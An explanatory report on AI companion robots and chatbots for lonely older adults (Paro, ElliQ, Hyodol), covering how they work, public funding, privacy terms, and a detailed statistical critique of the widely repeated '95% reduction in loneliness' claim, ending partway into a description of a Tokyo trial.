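# AI companions for widowed and isolated older adults: evidence of benefit and harm

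## What AI companions for older adults are and how they work

An AI companion is a robot, chatbot or voice service that keeps a person company over time. Those for older people include Paro, a robotic seal that reacts to stroking but does not talk; ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations; chatbots; and programs that imitate a dead spouse. Public agencies in the United States and South Korea supply some of these devices to older people at home. Makers present them mainly as a way to reduce loneliness, a word that people often use for two different conditions.

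### Loneliness, isolation and widowhood

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is a lack of contact with other people, whether or not it causes distress. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction (UN Geneva, 2025). Researchers can measure isolation by counting visits and phone calls, but they have to ask people whether they are lonely.

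Loneliness and social isolation can move in opposite directions after a spouse dies. In 2022, *Social Isolation, Social Support, and Loneliness Profiles Before and After Spousal Death* compared 749 bereaved people with about 8,000 who stayed married, matched by age and wealth. In the first year of widowhood, loneliness was about twice as common among women, and three times as common among men, as it had been more than two years before the death. After two years, it was still up by about half among women and had doubled among men. Loneliness rose even though social isolation fell by around 40% and stayed down, because the bereaved saw more of friends and family. Part of the explanation may be that the isolation measure covers only contact with people outside the home, so it doesn't count the loss of the spouse.

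Other studies found more variation. Lee and Schafer (2023), in *The Co-Evolution of Personal Networks and Loneliness Following Widowhood*, found that widowed Germans tended to gain close ties outside the family, then lose them over the years, and that larger circles of non-relatives only partly eased loneliness. Lee and Russell (2023), in *Understanding Loneliness Patterns Among Widowed Older Adults Over Time*, studied 137 widowed Americans. Loneliness stayed low in 88 of them and rose in 32, while the other 17 had been loneliest when still married and then improved. So widowhood alone is a poor guide to who needs a companion. A widow whose children call every day may still be lonely, and more calls may not end her loneliness.

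Loneliness and isolation are both associated with worse health. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that one in six people worldwide is lonely and links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. The introduction to a Japanese robot trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, cites pooled studies that associate loneliness with heart disease, stroke, mental disorders, dementia and early death. Illness also cuts people off from others, so these associations don't show that a device that lowers a loneliness score will lengthen a life. Earlier research reviewed in *Home Alone* tied both loneliness and isolation to mortality, but found that loneliness does not explain the harm from isolation. A companion might therefore reduce loneliness without reducing the risk from isolation.

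### Robotic pets: how Paro works

The engineer Takanori Shibata developed Paro at AIST, a Japanese research institute that dates the start of the work to 1993. Paro was meant to stand in for therapy animals in hospitals and nursing homes, many of which keep real animals out for fear of allergies, infections and bites. The robot looks like a baby harp seal, is 55 centimetres long and weighs a little under three kilograms.

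*Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004) describes an early model of PARO. The robot has sensors for touch, light, sound and posture under its white fur. The touch sensor is a kind of air bag, which keeps the body soft. Eight small motors move the eyelids, eyes, neck and flippers. A later version, described in *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, has three microphones, twelve touch sensors and touch-sensitive whiskers.

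Paro has a set of internal states that link its sensors to its movements. Each state is a number with an emotional label. Stroking, noise or rough handling changes the numbers, which decay with time. A planning layer uses the current states to choose a basic pattern, such as a pose or a movement. A second layer turns the pattern into motor commands and varies the speed and number of repetitions with the strength of the state, so a short list of patterns produces behaviour that people find hard to predict. Paro responds more directly to sudden events, such as by turning its head toward a loud sound. A daily rhythm adds sleepiness at certain hours.

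Paro also adapts to its owner. Its software gives stroking a positive value and hitting a negative one, links those values to what the robot was doing at the time, and gradually favours the behaviour that led to stroking. Paro can learn a name and makes sounds like those of a real seal pup, but it does not hold conversations. Wada and colleagues call the behaviour it starts on its own very primitive compared with a human being's. When Shibata and Sabanovic (2008) collected questionnaires from exhibition visitors in seven countries, people in Britain, Sweden and Italy were less inclined to talk to Paro, probably because it did not then understand their languages.

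### Talking robots: ElliQ and Hyodol

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, resembles a small desk lamp with a swivelling, faceless head beside a touch screen. It cannot move around the house. Most public information about how it works comes from the company or from papers its staff co-wrote. The software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot establish how it learns, as *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* noted in 2024. The description that follows is therefore the company's own.

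A camera and microphones first detect whether someone is near. On its help pages, Intuition Robotics describes ElliQ's camera as a motion detector that never records the user except for video calls and selfies, and the microphones as idle until they detect the name "ElliQ". The company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) is broader. It states that the sensors monitor the surroundings and ambient sound, partly to determine whether to start talking, and that the company may collect audio and video of the user's interactions. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that ElliQ can now also use the camera for balance and fall-risk tests. For families who want to know what the device can take in, the policy is the better guide because it is what the user agrees to.

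An algorithm decides whether it is a good time for ElliQ to speak. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) lists its inputs as the user's habits, an automatic estimate of their mood, how they responded to earlier suggestions, and the context in the day. In 2018 and 2019, the company adjusted how often ElliQ speaks first by testing it with about 200 people aged 62 to 97. If ElliQ asks a question and gets no answer within a few seconds, its microphones switch off, and at night it stays silent unless the user calls it. Some users still found the prompts surprising or annoying. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) profiles Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had an ElliQ for about four years. He likes it but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

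When the user responds, a program chooses one of three kinds of output: an action such as playing music, a line from a script, or a new reply from a large language model, a kind of AI trained on text that can carry on an open-ended conversation. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, announced this arrangement in January 2024, and his *New Year, New ElliQ!* (Skuler, 2024) explains that separate software monitors the conversation for invented or unsuitable answers. By January 2026 the company was using several language models with three layers of checks. The first is the models' own filters. The second, built by the company, intercepts medical advice and watches for signs of a mental health crisis, where it can substitute scripted text. The third is a set of fixed rules that keep the robot in character and require it to present itself as a machine. Oitzman and Demaitre report this design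 as the company described it and give no failure rate.

ElliQ's software classifies facts and opinions from conversation, stores them in a profile of the user, and draws on them later. In Skuler's example, a user mentions faith, family or hobbies while chatting about the meaning of life, and ElliQ might later use that to suggest a community event on Sunday. Other suggestions include stretching exercises, virtual trips to places like the Grand Canyon, and bingo with other users around the country. Users can ask ElliQ to forget a detail. Otherwise, the company keeps personal information for at least six years after a person stops using the service, unless the person withdraws consent. Even then, it may keep what the law requires.

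Relatives and clinicians can propose goals, such as more exercise. A relative's goal takes effect only if the user accepts it. Skuler told Oitzman and Demaitre that clinicians' goals also need the user's consent, but Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Building a companion* that health professionals whom the user has connected to ElliQ set some goals themselves, including medication instructions. Skuler is one of two Intuition Robotics employees among that paper's seven authors, so it makes sense to ask the company about the difference before linking a doctor's office to the device.

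The last step is an alert. With the user's explicit consent, ElliQ tells a designated "primary contact" about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. Skuler described one case to AARP, the American association for older people. A woman kept telling ElliQ that she felt ill, the robot asked whether it could inform her contact, and she ended up in an emergency room with a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. This is a single case, reported by the robot's maker. ElliQ does not call an ambulance, and Intuition Robotics tells users to call 911 themselves. Skuler says the robot does nothing without permission, but the privacy policy allows the company to share personal information in an emergency without notice, though it does not require the company to do so.

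South Korea's most widespread counterpart, Hyodol, is a soft doll about 50 centimetres tall that its maker modelled on a grandchild. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes touch sensors in the head, hands, ears and body, along with microphones and motion sensors. The doll asks each day about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. It also sings, runs quizzes and exercises, offers religious material and converses freely. It asks users to hold its hand to confirm that they have taken a pill, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*. Hyodol differs from ElliQ most in that it sends all monitoring data to the user's guardian and the local welfare centre through an app.

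### Chatbots, voice services and griefbots

A companion chatbot converses as a talking robot does but has no body. The user types or speaks, and the program sends the message to a language model with a description of the character it should play and often some stored notes about the user. The reply comes back as text or a synthetic voice. A chatbot has no sensors in the room and cannot detect that someone has just come home, so the user usually has to start the conversation. Berlinger and colleagues also note that users can pick or reshape the character of some chatbots, while ElliQ's maker fixes its character and the limits on what it will do. The categories overlap, however, and a 2023 survey of the field, *Qualitative Analysis of Conversational Chatbots to Alleviate Loneliness in Older Adults*, classifies ElliQ as a chatbot.

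Spoken conversation with a language model can be awkward. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises interviews about one companion robot that uses a language model, with 17 people in London and 8 outpatients in Osaka who had mild cognitive impairment. Participants saw value in the robot's company but worried about slow replies, clumsy turn-taking, shallow conversation and privacy.

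Smart speakers are older and simpler. A device such as Amazon's Echo answers questions and carries out commands after it detects its wake word. O'Brien (2026) writes in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* that a smart speaker is the closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot. Phone services let people talk to a chatbot over an ordinary telephone line. Software turns the person's speech into text, a model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Such a service can call at a set time and needs no new equipment in the home.

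A griefbot, or deadbot, is a chatbot, voice or avatar that imitates a particular dead person, such as a widow's husband, using the person's messages or recordings, or descriptions of their traits. The other systems present a character who is new to the user.

### Dementia or living alone

The robotic pet Paro and the cheaper Joy for All cats and dogs came out of efforts to calm older adults with dementia without drugs, often in group care. A person can hold and stroke a robotic pet without having to follow a conversation. US regulators classed Paro as a medical device in 2009. Its use was never limited to people with dementia. In the day-centre study by Wada and colleagues, 15 of the 23 women did not have the condition.

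ElliQ is for people over 60 who live alone or spend most of the day by themselves. Users must be able to hear, speak and touch a screen. Broadbent and colleagues found that it best suits people who do not consider themselves socially active. Intuition Robotics, which sells it as a consumer device, says it is not suitable for people with severe cognitive impairment. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* features Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland with chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease, who uses ElliQ for audiobooks, chair exercises and help with remembering ten medications.

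Hyodol fits into both groups. Most of its users are older people at home, but it is also a doll to cuddle. In *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots*, caregivers in long-term care expected its softness to engage people with advanced dementia, who rely more on their senses than on words. Staff expectations are weak evidence of how residents would respond.

### Where the devices are and who pays

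New York State was the first large public customer for ElliQ. In May 2022 its Office for the Aging began a programme for more than 800 older adults (HomeCare, 2022). Local offices for the aging choose the recipients, and the state pays, so the device is free for both residents and local agencies. The most recent count is unreliable. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), an AI-assisted local news item, cites the Associated Press for a figure of about 750 placed out of roughly 900, but later states that some 900 are in homes. Either number is small for a state of New York's size.

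Washington State went further in March 2026, when it began to cover ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, after a pilot that started in two rural counties in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports a statewide payment code and no cap on the number of eligible people. Skuler calls it the first full Medicaid reimbursement of a social robot in the country. According to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), the scheme is for adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities who are in one of two long-term care programmes, Community First Choice or Roads to Community Living. They must already receive services in their own homes and meet financial and functional tests. Loneliness alone is not enough to qualify,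 although some reports have described the scheme as one for older adults living alone.

Provision is patchier elsewhere in the United States. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that Wisconsin and Florida supply ElliQ to selected groups through Medicaid or their aging departments, and AARP adds Michigan and Maryland. State rules vary on which smart devices Medicaid may buy for people at home. Broadbent and colleagues counted 15 programmes in the United States and Canada by early 2024, run by governments, health organisations and charities. Older people paid nothing in any of them.

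South Korea uses AI companions on a larger scale. *In Ageing South Korea, AI Companion Dolls Help Lonely Seniors Battle Isolation* (Devadasan, 2026) reports that about 14,500 Hyodol dolls were in use by June 2026, including those in private ownership, government programmes and care facilities. The government subsidises public healthcare institutions that adopt digital technology in old-age care, to make up for a shortage of staff. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* describes a pilot of an upgraded Hyodol chatbot that also includes people with disabilities and middle-aged men. In Japan, the city of Okayama made Paro eligible for long-term care insurance.

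Anyone outside such a programme pays for ElliQ directly. The price list that Intuition Robotics showed in June 2026 had three plans, each with a one-time fee of $249:

| Plan | Monthly rate | Due at the start, with the fee | 30-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month to month | $59 | $308 | No |
| 12 months | $49 | $837 | Yes |
| 24 months | $39 | $1,185 | Yes |

The longer plans renew automatically for another 12 or 24 months. Subscribers lease the robot, which stops working without a subscription. According to its help pages, the company charges $1,500 for a device not returned within 45 days of cancellation.

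### The people around a device

The user is the person the companion talks to. An ElliQ user accepts or refuses goals, names contacts and decides what those contacts may learn. Someone else has often bought the device, which can be given as a gift, and someone else may also have plugged it in and answered the first questions.

That other person, the organiser, is the relative or friend who set up the system and who pays for it, administers it or receives its alerts. The nearest equivalent in ElliQ is the primary contact, the only contact with full access to the caregiver app. Other trusted contacts can send messages and make video calls. Berlinger and colleagues recount that the company's developers debated whether a caregiver who pays should have a claim on the user's data, and decided that the user should control it. The app nonetheless lets caregivers monitor how much the person engages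 with the robot, so an organiser can learn a good deal without hearing the conversations.

When public money pays for a companion, a care agency is involved. In New York, the local office for the aging selects the recipient. In Washington, a case manager orders the device as part of the client's care plan, and Intuition Robotics' *Meet ElliQ* directs case managers to contact the company to change a client's authorisation. South Korean welfare centres also receive the readings from Hyodol. A private purchase may involve no agency, in which case the organiser is the only outsider watching.

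Intuition Robotics continues to own the robot after placing it in a user's home. It also updates the software every three or four weeks, staffs a support line on weekdays and stores the data. The company says on its help pages that it complies with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, but its privacy policy states that the law does not apply to the service and that the company makes its best reasonable efforts to follow the rules anyway. That promise gives users less to rely on than a statute would. If another firm buys Intuition Robotics, users' personal data will go to the buyer.

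## How to check a claim that a companion reduces loneliness

The most widely repeated claim about ElliQ is that it brought a "95% reduction in loneliness" to older people in New York. State officials, news outlets and ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, have used the figure since August 2023, and in 2026 the company reported another 95% figure from Washington State. The New York claim is good to practise on because enough of the numbers behind it are public for a reader to check it with a calculator.

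### What a loneliness score can show

Most researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale or a shorter version of it. The review *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* found one or the other in most of the nine studies it covered. The registry entry for Baycrest's ElliQ trial, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, explains the scoring. The full scale has 20 questions, of which 11 are about loneliness, such as how often the person lacks companionship, and nine are about connection, such as how often there are people to talk to. Each answer runs from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The researcher reverses the scores for the nine connection questions, so that "often" counts as 1, and adds up the answers. Totals range from 20 to 80, and a higher total means a lonelier person. People who take the test twice tend to get similar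 scores, according to the study protocol *Technology Acceptance of a Social Robot (LOVOT) Among Single Older Adults*.

Scores on this scale run from 20 to 80, so the largest possible fall is 75%, and a fall of 95% is impossible. A woman who starts at 50 would have to end at 2.5. Even if the 95% applies only to her 30 points above the minimum, she would end at 21.5, which means answering almost every question like someone who is never lonely.

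So the 95% must be a share of people, and a large share of people can improve by only a tiny amount. Suppose 20 people each start with a loneliness score of 50, 19 of them drop by one point, and one stays the same. Then 95% of the group is less lonely, but the average score has fallen by less than 2%.

### Where the 95% comes from

The fullest public account of the maker's survey is a company blog post, *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023). Intuition Robotics gave a questionnaire to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. Of those, 95.9% (about 166 people) reported less loneliness. Andruszkiewicz correctly gives the figure as a share of respondents, but writes that ElliQ "reduced loneliness" for them, which assumes that the robot was the cause.

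New York's number rests on a smaller group. Broadbent and colleagues give the state's sample as 107 older adults who had had the robot for at least 30 days. Some of them were also among the 173, and others started later. Ninety-five percent of 107 is about 102 people. The announcement did not make this easy to see. As the trade body for the active-aging industry carried it, in ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), it described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers and gave no sample size, so most readers would take the result to cover all 800. (The headline also moved the pilot from New York State to New York City.)

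Headlines then repeatedly presented the share of users who reported less loneliness as the size of the reduction. The local news item *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors* states at the top that ElliQ reduces loneliness "by 95%", but further down that 95% of participants reported a reduction. Fortune (2023) was closer, reporting that 95% of the robot's users felt less lonely, but the figure should have been 95% of the users who answered a survey. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers'* (2024), Intuition Robotics itself asked what a 95% reduction means exactly, but answered with a count of how often people used the robot. In February 2026, *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) still credited ElliQ with "reducing loneliness by 95%". The company's sales page for healthcare organisations, *Turning trusted relationships into better health support*, also still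 presents "reduction in loneliness" as a percentage.

By 2026 the 95% figure was out of date in another way, because the people who answered in 2023 were rating a robot that talked mostly from scripts and did not yet have its large language model. The figure is not evidence about the newer version, which may be better or worse company.

### The people missing from the survey

The percentage of people who report feeling less lonely depends on whether one divides by everyone asked or only by those who answered. Broadbent and colleagues report a stricter count, in which 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely with the robot. This appears to be the same survey, since the numbers of people asked and answering are identical. The table gives both counts as a percentage of everyone the company asked.

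| Group | Number of people | Less lonely, maker's count (about 166) | Agreed or strongly agreed (about 138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 173 | 96% | 80% |
| Received the survey | 278 | 60% | 50% |
| Ever received an ElliQ | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

Andruszkiewicz does not explain in the text which answers the company counted as a reduction, and the company may have included a milder one. Broadbent and colleagues found that 74% of respondents called their quality of life better or very much better since getting the robot. Adding those who chose the milder "somewhat better" raised the share to 90%.

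The 60% is a minimum because it counts all 105 people who did not answer as not helped by the robot, though some of them surely were. If all of them had felt less lonely, the share would be 97%. The true share for the 278 lies between these figures. It is probably below the 96% found among the people who answered, because they had used the robot on more days than the others. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend following up the non-responders.

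The bottom row matters more. The company surveyed only people who had kept using ElliQ for at least 30 days, and respondents had been registered for over nine months on average. Anyone who found the robot irritating and returned it in the second week was left out. Researchers call this survivor selection, because the people who remain to answer are those for whom the robot worked, or at least did no harm. The rule was meant to give a relationship time to develop, and it suits a study of how long-term users feel. But an agency about to buy 100 robots needs to know what will happen to all 100 people who receive them. If, to invent a number, 30 of those robots came back within a month and the other 70 users answered as the 278 did, the agency could still announce 96% with only about 42 favourable answers for its 100 robots.

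### A questionnaire about the robot

The survey used CoBot-I-7, a short version of the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I). ElliQ's maker uses the scale, but academics developed it. The University of Auckland's *Could AI-powered 'companion' robots combat loneliness?* (2023) describes it as a measure then in development by a group that included the health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent and the Duke University psychiatrist Murali Doraiswamy. The scale uses short, plain questions about loneliness, health, mood and thinking, and ends with one on quality of life. Broadbent and colleagues chose it because they considered the alternatives too complex for users to complete, which is a fair concern when the user is 85 and reading from a small screen.

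Asking people whether they feel less lonely with ElliQ is convenient, but it can't provide a baseline (a measurement from before the change) because nobody can answer the question before ElliQ arrives. A control group without a robot can't answer it either. The UCLA questions work in both situations because they don't mention a robot.

The meaning of a "yes" is also somewhat unclear. A widow may honestly agree that she feels less lonely when the robot is with her, because the evening passes more easily with something talking in the room. She may still be as lonely over the whole week as she was a year ago. The question compares moments with the robot to moments without it, but most people will take "reduces loneliness" to mean that she is less lonely in general.

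ElliQ also asked the questions itself. Many of the early testers regarded it as a friend, and plenty of people would find it awkward to tell a friend that their company has not helped. Nobody has measured how much this raised the scores. It would have been better for a stranger with no stake in the answers to ask the questions by phone.

Broadbent and colleagues' paper has eight authors, three of whom work for Intuition Robotics, including its chief executive, Dor Skuler. Broadbent told the trade journalist Eugene Demaitre that the study was "primarily run by the company itself" (Demaitre, 2024, *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*). According to the University of Auckland's article, Broadbent and Doraiswamy have both advised technology companies. These ties don't make the survey answers false, and Broadbent and colleagues are more candid in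 the paper than the publicity that followed. They acknowledge possible response bias, note that the programmes did not all record the same facts about their users, and call for randomized trials. But the company that sells the robot was involved in both the survey and the paper, which is a reason to want a second study from someone else.

The word "randomized" in coverage of the survey deserves suspicion. Andruszkiewicz writes of a "randomized group" of users, and Demaitre of "randomized controls", but everyone in the survey had an ElliQ. Choosing respondents at random helps make a sample representative, but finding out whether the robot causes anything requires randomly assigning who gets one, which the survey did not do.

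### What would have happened without the robot

If the company had measured loneliness properly, with the UCLA scale, on the day it installed each robot and again six months later, a drop in scores would be much better evidence than the survey. It still would not show that ElliQ caused the drop.

Loneliness changes over time even without any intervention, and it changes a lot after a death. In the bereavement study described earlier, loneliness eased after the first year. If a daughter buys her father a robot three months after the funeral, he is therefore likely to become less lonely over the next two years even if the robot has no effect, and she will naturally credit the robot.

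Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Anyone's score moves around from week to week. If a programme admits people because they scored high, it will catch some of them in an unusually bad week, and their next scores will tend to be closer to normal. The expected size of the drop follows from a short formula:

expected second score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

Here r is the correlation between two tests of the same people. It is 1 if the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 if it does not predict it at all. Suppose older people in a district average 40, r is 0.7, and the programme admits people who average 55. At the second test they should average 40 + 0.7 × 15, or 50.5, a fall of 4.5 points even if nobody received a robot. This fall grows as an agency selects more strictly for loneliness, though such selection is otherwise sensible.

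A control group lets researchers separate a companion's effect from other changes in loneliness. They recruit everyone by the same rule, randomly assign who gets the companion, and measure both groups on the same dates. The passage of time, the season and regression to the mean should then affect both groups equally, so researchers can subtract the control group's change from the companion group's. Without a control group, even a clear improvement may have another cause. The review *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* makes this point about a pilot with no comparison group, in which 15 single older adults became less lonely after repeated sessions with the robot LOVOT.

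What the control group does during the trial also matters. Often its members wait for their own robot. Such a trial can show that having the robot is better than waiting, but part of the benefit may come from the technician's visits or the pleasure of being chosen. If the control group gets weekly phone calls instead, the trial can show whether the robot is better than the calls, which most families would find more useful to know.

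Drop-out can bias the results of even a randomized trial. Suppose six of ten people with a companion improve by five points, while the other four do not improve and quit. The average improvement is five points among those who finished, but three among all ten. Good reports therefore state how many people left each group and, where possible, include them in the analysis. The Japanese robot trial *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports its drop-outs. It screened 76 people, excluded three who were not lonely enough, and assigned 36 to a robot and 37 to a control group. Two people left the robot group and three left the control group. The trial analysed only the 68 who finished, but leaving out the other five is unlikely to have changed the result much because the losses were small and nearly equal.

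### How large is the effect?

An effect size puts the difference between two groups on a common scale. For a before-and-after trial, one usual version is:

effect size = (fall in the companion group − fall in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and here it comes from the scores at the start. The following numbers are invented and assume a standard deviation of 10 points on the UCLA scale.

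| Group | Average before | Average after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| Control | 51 | 48 | 3 |

Loneliness scores fell by 7 points in the companion group and by 3 in the control group, which had no companion. Only the 4-point difference can be attributed to the companion, even if a brochure cites all 7. Dividing 4 by the standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size of 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

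A change in a loneliness score is easier to judge when translated into answers to the questionnaire. A four-point drop on the UCLA scale is equivalent to four of the 20 answers improving by one step each, for example from "often" to "sometimes". The person and their family can then decide whether that is worth $59 a month.

How far to trust the 0.4 depends on the number of participants. With 30 people in each group, the plausible range runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the companion may have done nothing or helped a great deal. Researchers also differ over which standard deviation to divide by, so small differences between two trials' effect sizes mean little.

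No one can calculate an effect size for ElliQ from the maker's survey. It has no "before" column and no control row.

### The 2022 survey and the Washington pilot

Two other sets of figures about ElliQ are in circulation, and both have the same gaps. For the *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (Skuler, 2022), the company surveyed 40 volunteers, online or by phone, who had lived with the robot for 221 days on average. The report names the UCLA scale as its measure, but its text gives no UCLA scores. Instead, it gives the users' agreement with statements about ElliQ: most agreed that the robot made them feel less alone, the rest were neutral, and none disagreed. One would expect no complaints from 40 people who volunteered to talk about a product they had kept for seven months. Skuler nonetheless concludes that the study shows a companion robot can be effective against loneliness.

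The Washington figures come from a pilot on the state's Pacific coast. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (June 2023) reported that the Olympic Area Agency on Aging had selected 20 older people to have an ElliQ free for a year, and The Daily World's *Robot could improve health in aging population* also gives 20 devices. The pilot is therefore older than the 2024 start that some accounts give. When Washington's Medicaid programme began to cover the robot in March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced that 95% of current participants reported reduced loneliness. In the same press release, the company also reported that 43% felt "safer, less lonely, and less anxious".

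The press release does not give the number of people who answered. If there were 20 or fewer, 95% must mean 19 of 20 or 18 of 19, and one more dissatisfied person would have lowered it to about 90%. The 43% fits neither group, since 8 of 20 is 40% and 9 of 20 is 45%. So the two percentages must come from different sets of answers, or from more people than the original 20. The wording may explain some of the gap, because a person who felt less lonely but no safer might not count toward the 43%. The agency's own 2025 report on the pilot, which Berlinger and colleagues cite, may be a better source. Another agency thinking of following Washington's example should ask for the number of respondents and the exact questions.

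The 95% figure appeared again in a survey of a different group in a different state, possibly with a different questionnaire. This doesn't necessarily confirm the first result, because people who have kept a free robot and then answer questions about it will usually be positive, and two surveys with the same weakness can agree for that reason alone.

### The Baycrest trial

Baycrest, a Canadian centre for research and care in old age, registered a proper test of ElliQ, a randomized trial that began in March 2019. A second site was planned at the Jewish Senior Living Group in San Francisco. Participants had to be at least 70, live alone and have little daily contact with technology. Half would get ElliQ for eight weeks while the other half waited, and then the waiting group would get it. Everyone would complete the UCLA scale at the start, in week 9 and in week 18.

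The week 9 comparison matters most, because by then only one group has lived with the robot. By week 18, that group would have been without it for about two months, so its scores would show whether any benefit lasts after the robot is gone, which hardly any survey covers. The researchers also named the UCLA score as their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

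The trial had several weaknesses. Participants necessarily knew whether they had a robot, which might have influenced their answers. Eight weeks is short enough that novelty could have affected the results. Participants did not have to be lonely to enroll, and people who start with a low loneliness score have little room to improve. The trial also enrolled only 54 of the planned 100 people. By a standard calculation that compares only the final scores of two equal groups, a trial with 100 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.56. With 54 people, the effect would have to be about 0.76 for the same 80% chance, which is close to large by the rule of thumb. The registry gives no reason for the shortfall, though the last months of the trial coincided with the first wave of Covid-19.

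The registry lists the trial as completed in July 2020. More than six years later, searches of PubMed and the wider web find no published results.

Small trials go unpublished for many reasons, including the pandemic, and a result from 54 people might have been inconclusive anyway, so the missing result is not evidence that ElliQ failed. But disappointing trials are less likely to be published than successful ones, so a reader should not assume the result was good either. The trial's absence from later discussion is also odd. The registered plan had Intuition Robotics staff helping to install the robots, yet in 2024 Broadbent and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company, called for randomized trials without mentioning that one had already finished. Broadbent told Demaitre the same year that a randomized trial would be the next step for ElliQ. In August 2026 Berlinger and colleagues,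 again including Skuler, wrote that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist, and their reference list contains no controlled trial of ElliQ. A large buyer is in a good position to ask both Baycrest and the company what the trial found.

### Agencies that cannot wait

People who run services for older adults can reasonably reply that their clients are lonely now and a large trial takes years. The product also changes in the meantime. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every few weeks, and the robot that Baycrest tested in 2019 had no large language model. Broadbent and colleagues argue that data from ordinary use show how a device performs in real homes and may bring it to patients sooner. Broadbent also told Demaitre that academics can't afford to give robots to 200 people, and that observational studies are still valuable.

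The survey of 173 people is decent evidence that many of those who keep ElliQ for months like having it around, and 56% of respondents agreed that it helped them connect with other people. An agency could reasonably offer the robot on that basis to people who want one, particularly if they can give it back, since a decision that is easy to reverse needs less proof than a permanent one. But the agency can't tell its board or a legislature that loneliness will fall by 95%.

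The argument about cost is weaker when it comes from a public programme, because the programme is already paying for the robots. Suppose it has 100 robots and 200 suitable applicants. If it draws lots, and asks all 200 people the UCLA questions before the first delivery and again three months later, it has a randomized trial with a waiting list, and the only added cost is some phone calls. The trial doesn't reduce the number of people who get a robot. The Japanese trial screened its participants with a three-question version of the scale, so length is no great obstacle. Agency staff or an outside evaluator should make the calls, and they should include the people who sent the robot back. Universities may be willing to help. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Grover and Burt, 2026) describes an initiative at the University of Texas Medical Branch to evaluate tools that may help with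 social isolation and other problems of old age.

New York had more than 800 places to fill from 2022 onward. If it had assigned the first few hundred by lottery, other states would have learned far more from the results than they did from the survey.

A family can't run a trial on one person, but it can record a UCLA loneliness score before the person starts using the companion and again after a month or two, with someone other than the robot asking the questions. For the reasons above, a drop of a few points doesn't prove the companion helped. But if the score hasn't changed and the person doesn't much enjoy the companion, that is useful to know before a trial period ends.

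### A checklist for any claim about loneliness

1. Find out whether the percentage counts people or points on a scale. If it counts people, ask how much they changed.
2. Ask how many people received the companion, how many of them got the survey and how many answered. Recalculate the percentage with the largest of those numbers.
3. Read the actual questions. If they mention the robot, there is no baseline.
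4. Look for a loneliness score from before the companion arrived.
5. Look for a control group, and check that chance decided who was in it. The word "randomized" is not enough.
6. Check how many people left each group, and whether the analysis included them.
7. Ask for the effect size and the range around it, then turn it back into points on the scale.
8. Find out who ran the study, who paid for it and who, or what, asked the questions.
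9. Compare the participants and the version of the product with the person and the device at hand. A result from healthy 70-year-olds with an older model may not apply to a recently widowed man of 88.
10. Search a trial registry for finished studies without results, and ask the maker about them.

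## Choosing a companion for an older person who lives alone

No one has published a study comparing ElliQ with a control group, but researchers have tested several other talking robots, smart speakers and chatbots this way. The studies are small and most lasted only weeks, but many of the participants lived alone and did not have dementia. The results suggest a modest drop in loneliness. In the best of these trials, however, people wrote much of what the robot read out.

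### The Tokyo trial: a robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports the strongest evidence about people living at home, from a trial in and around Tokyo. The 73 participants were at least 65, lived alone and had scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. Those who finished were 82 years old on average, and 94% were women. The trial excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments. One group had BOCCO emo, a small humanoid robot, at home for four weeks. The other group received nothing during that time but could try the robot afterwards.

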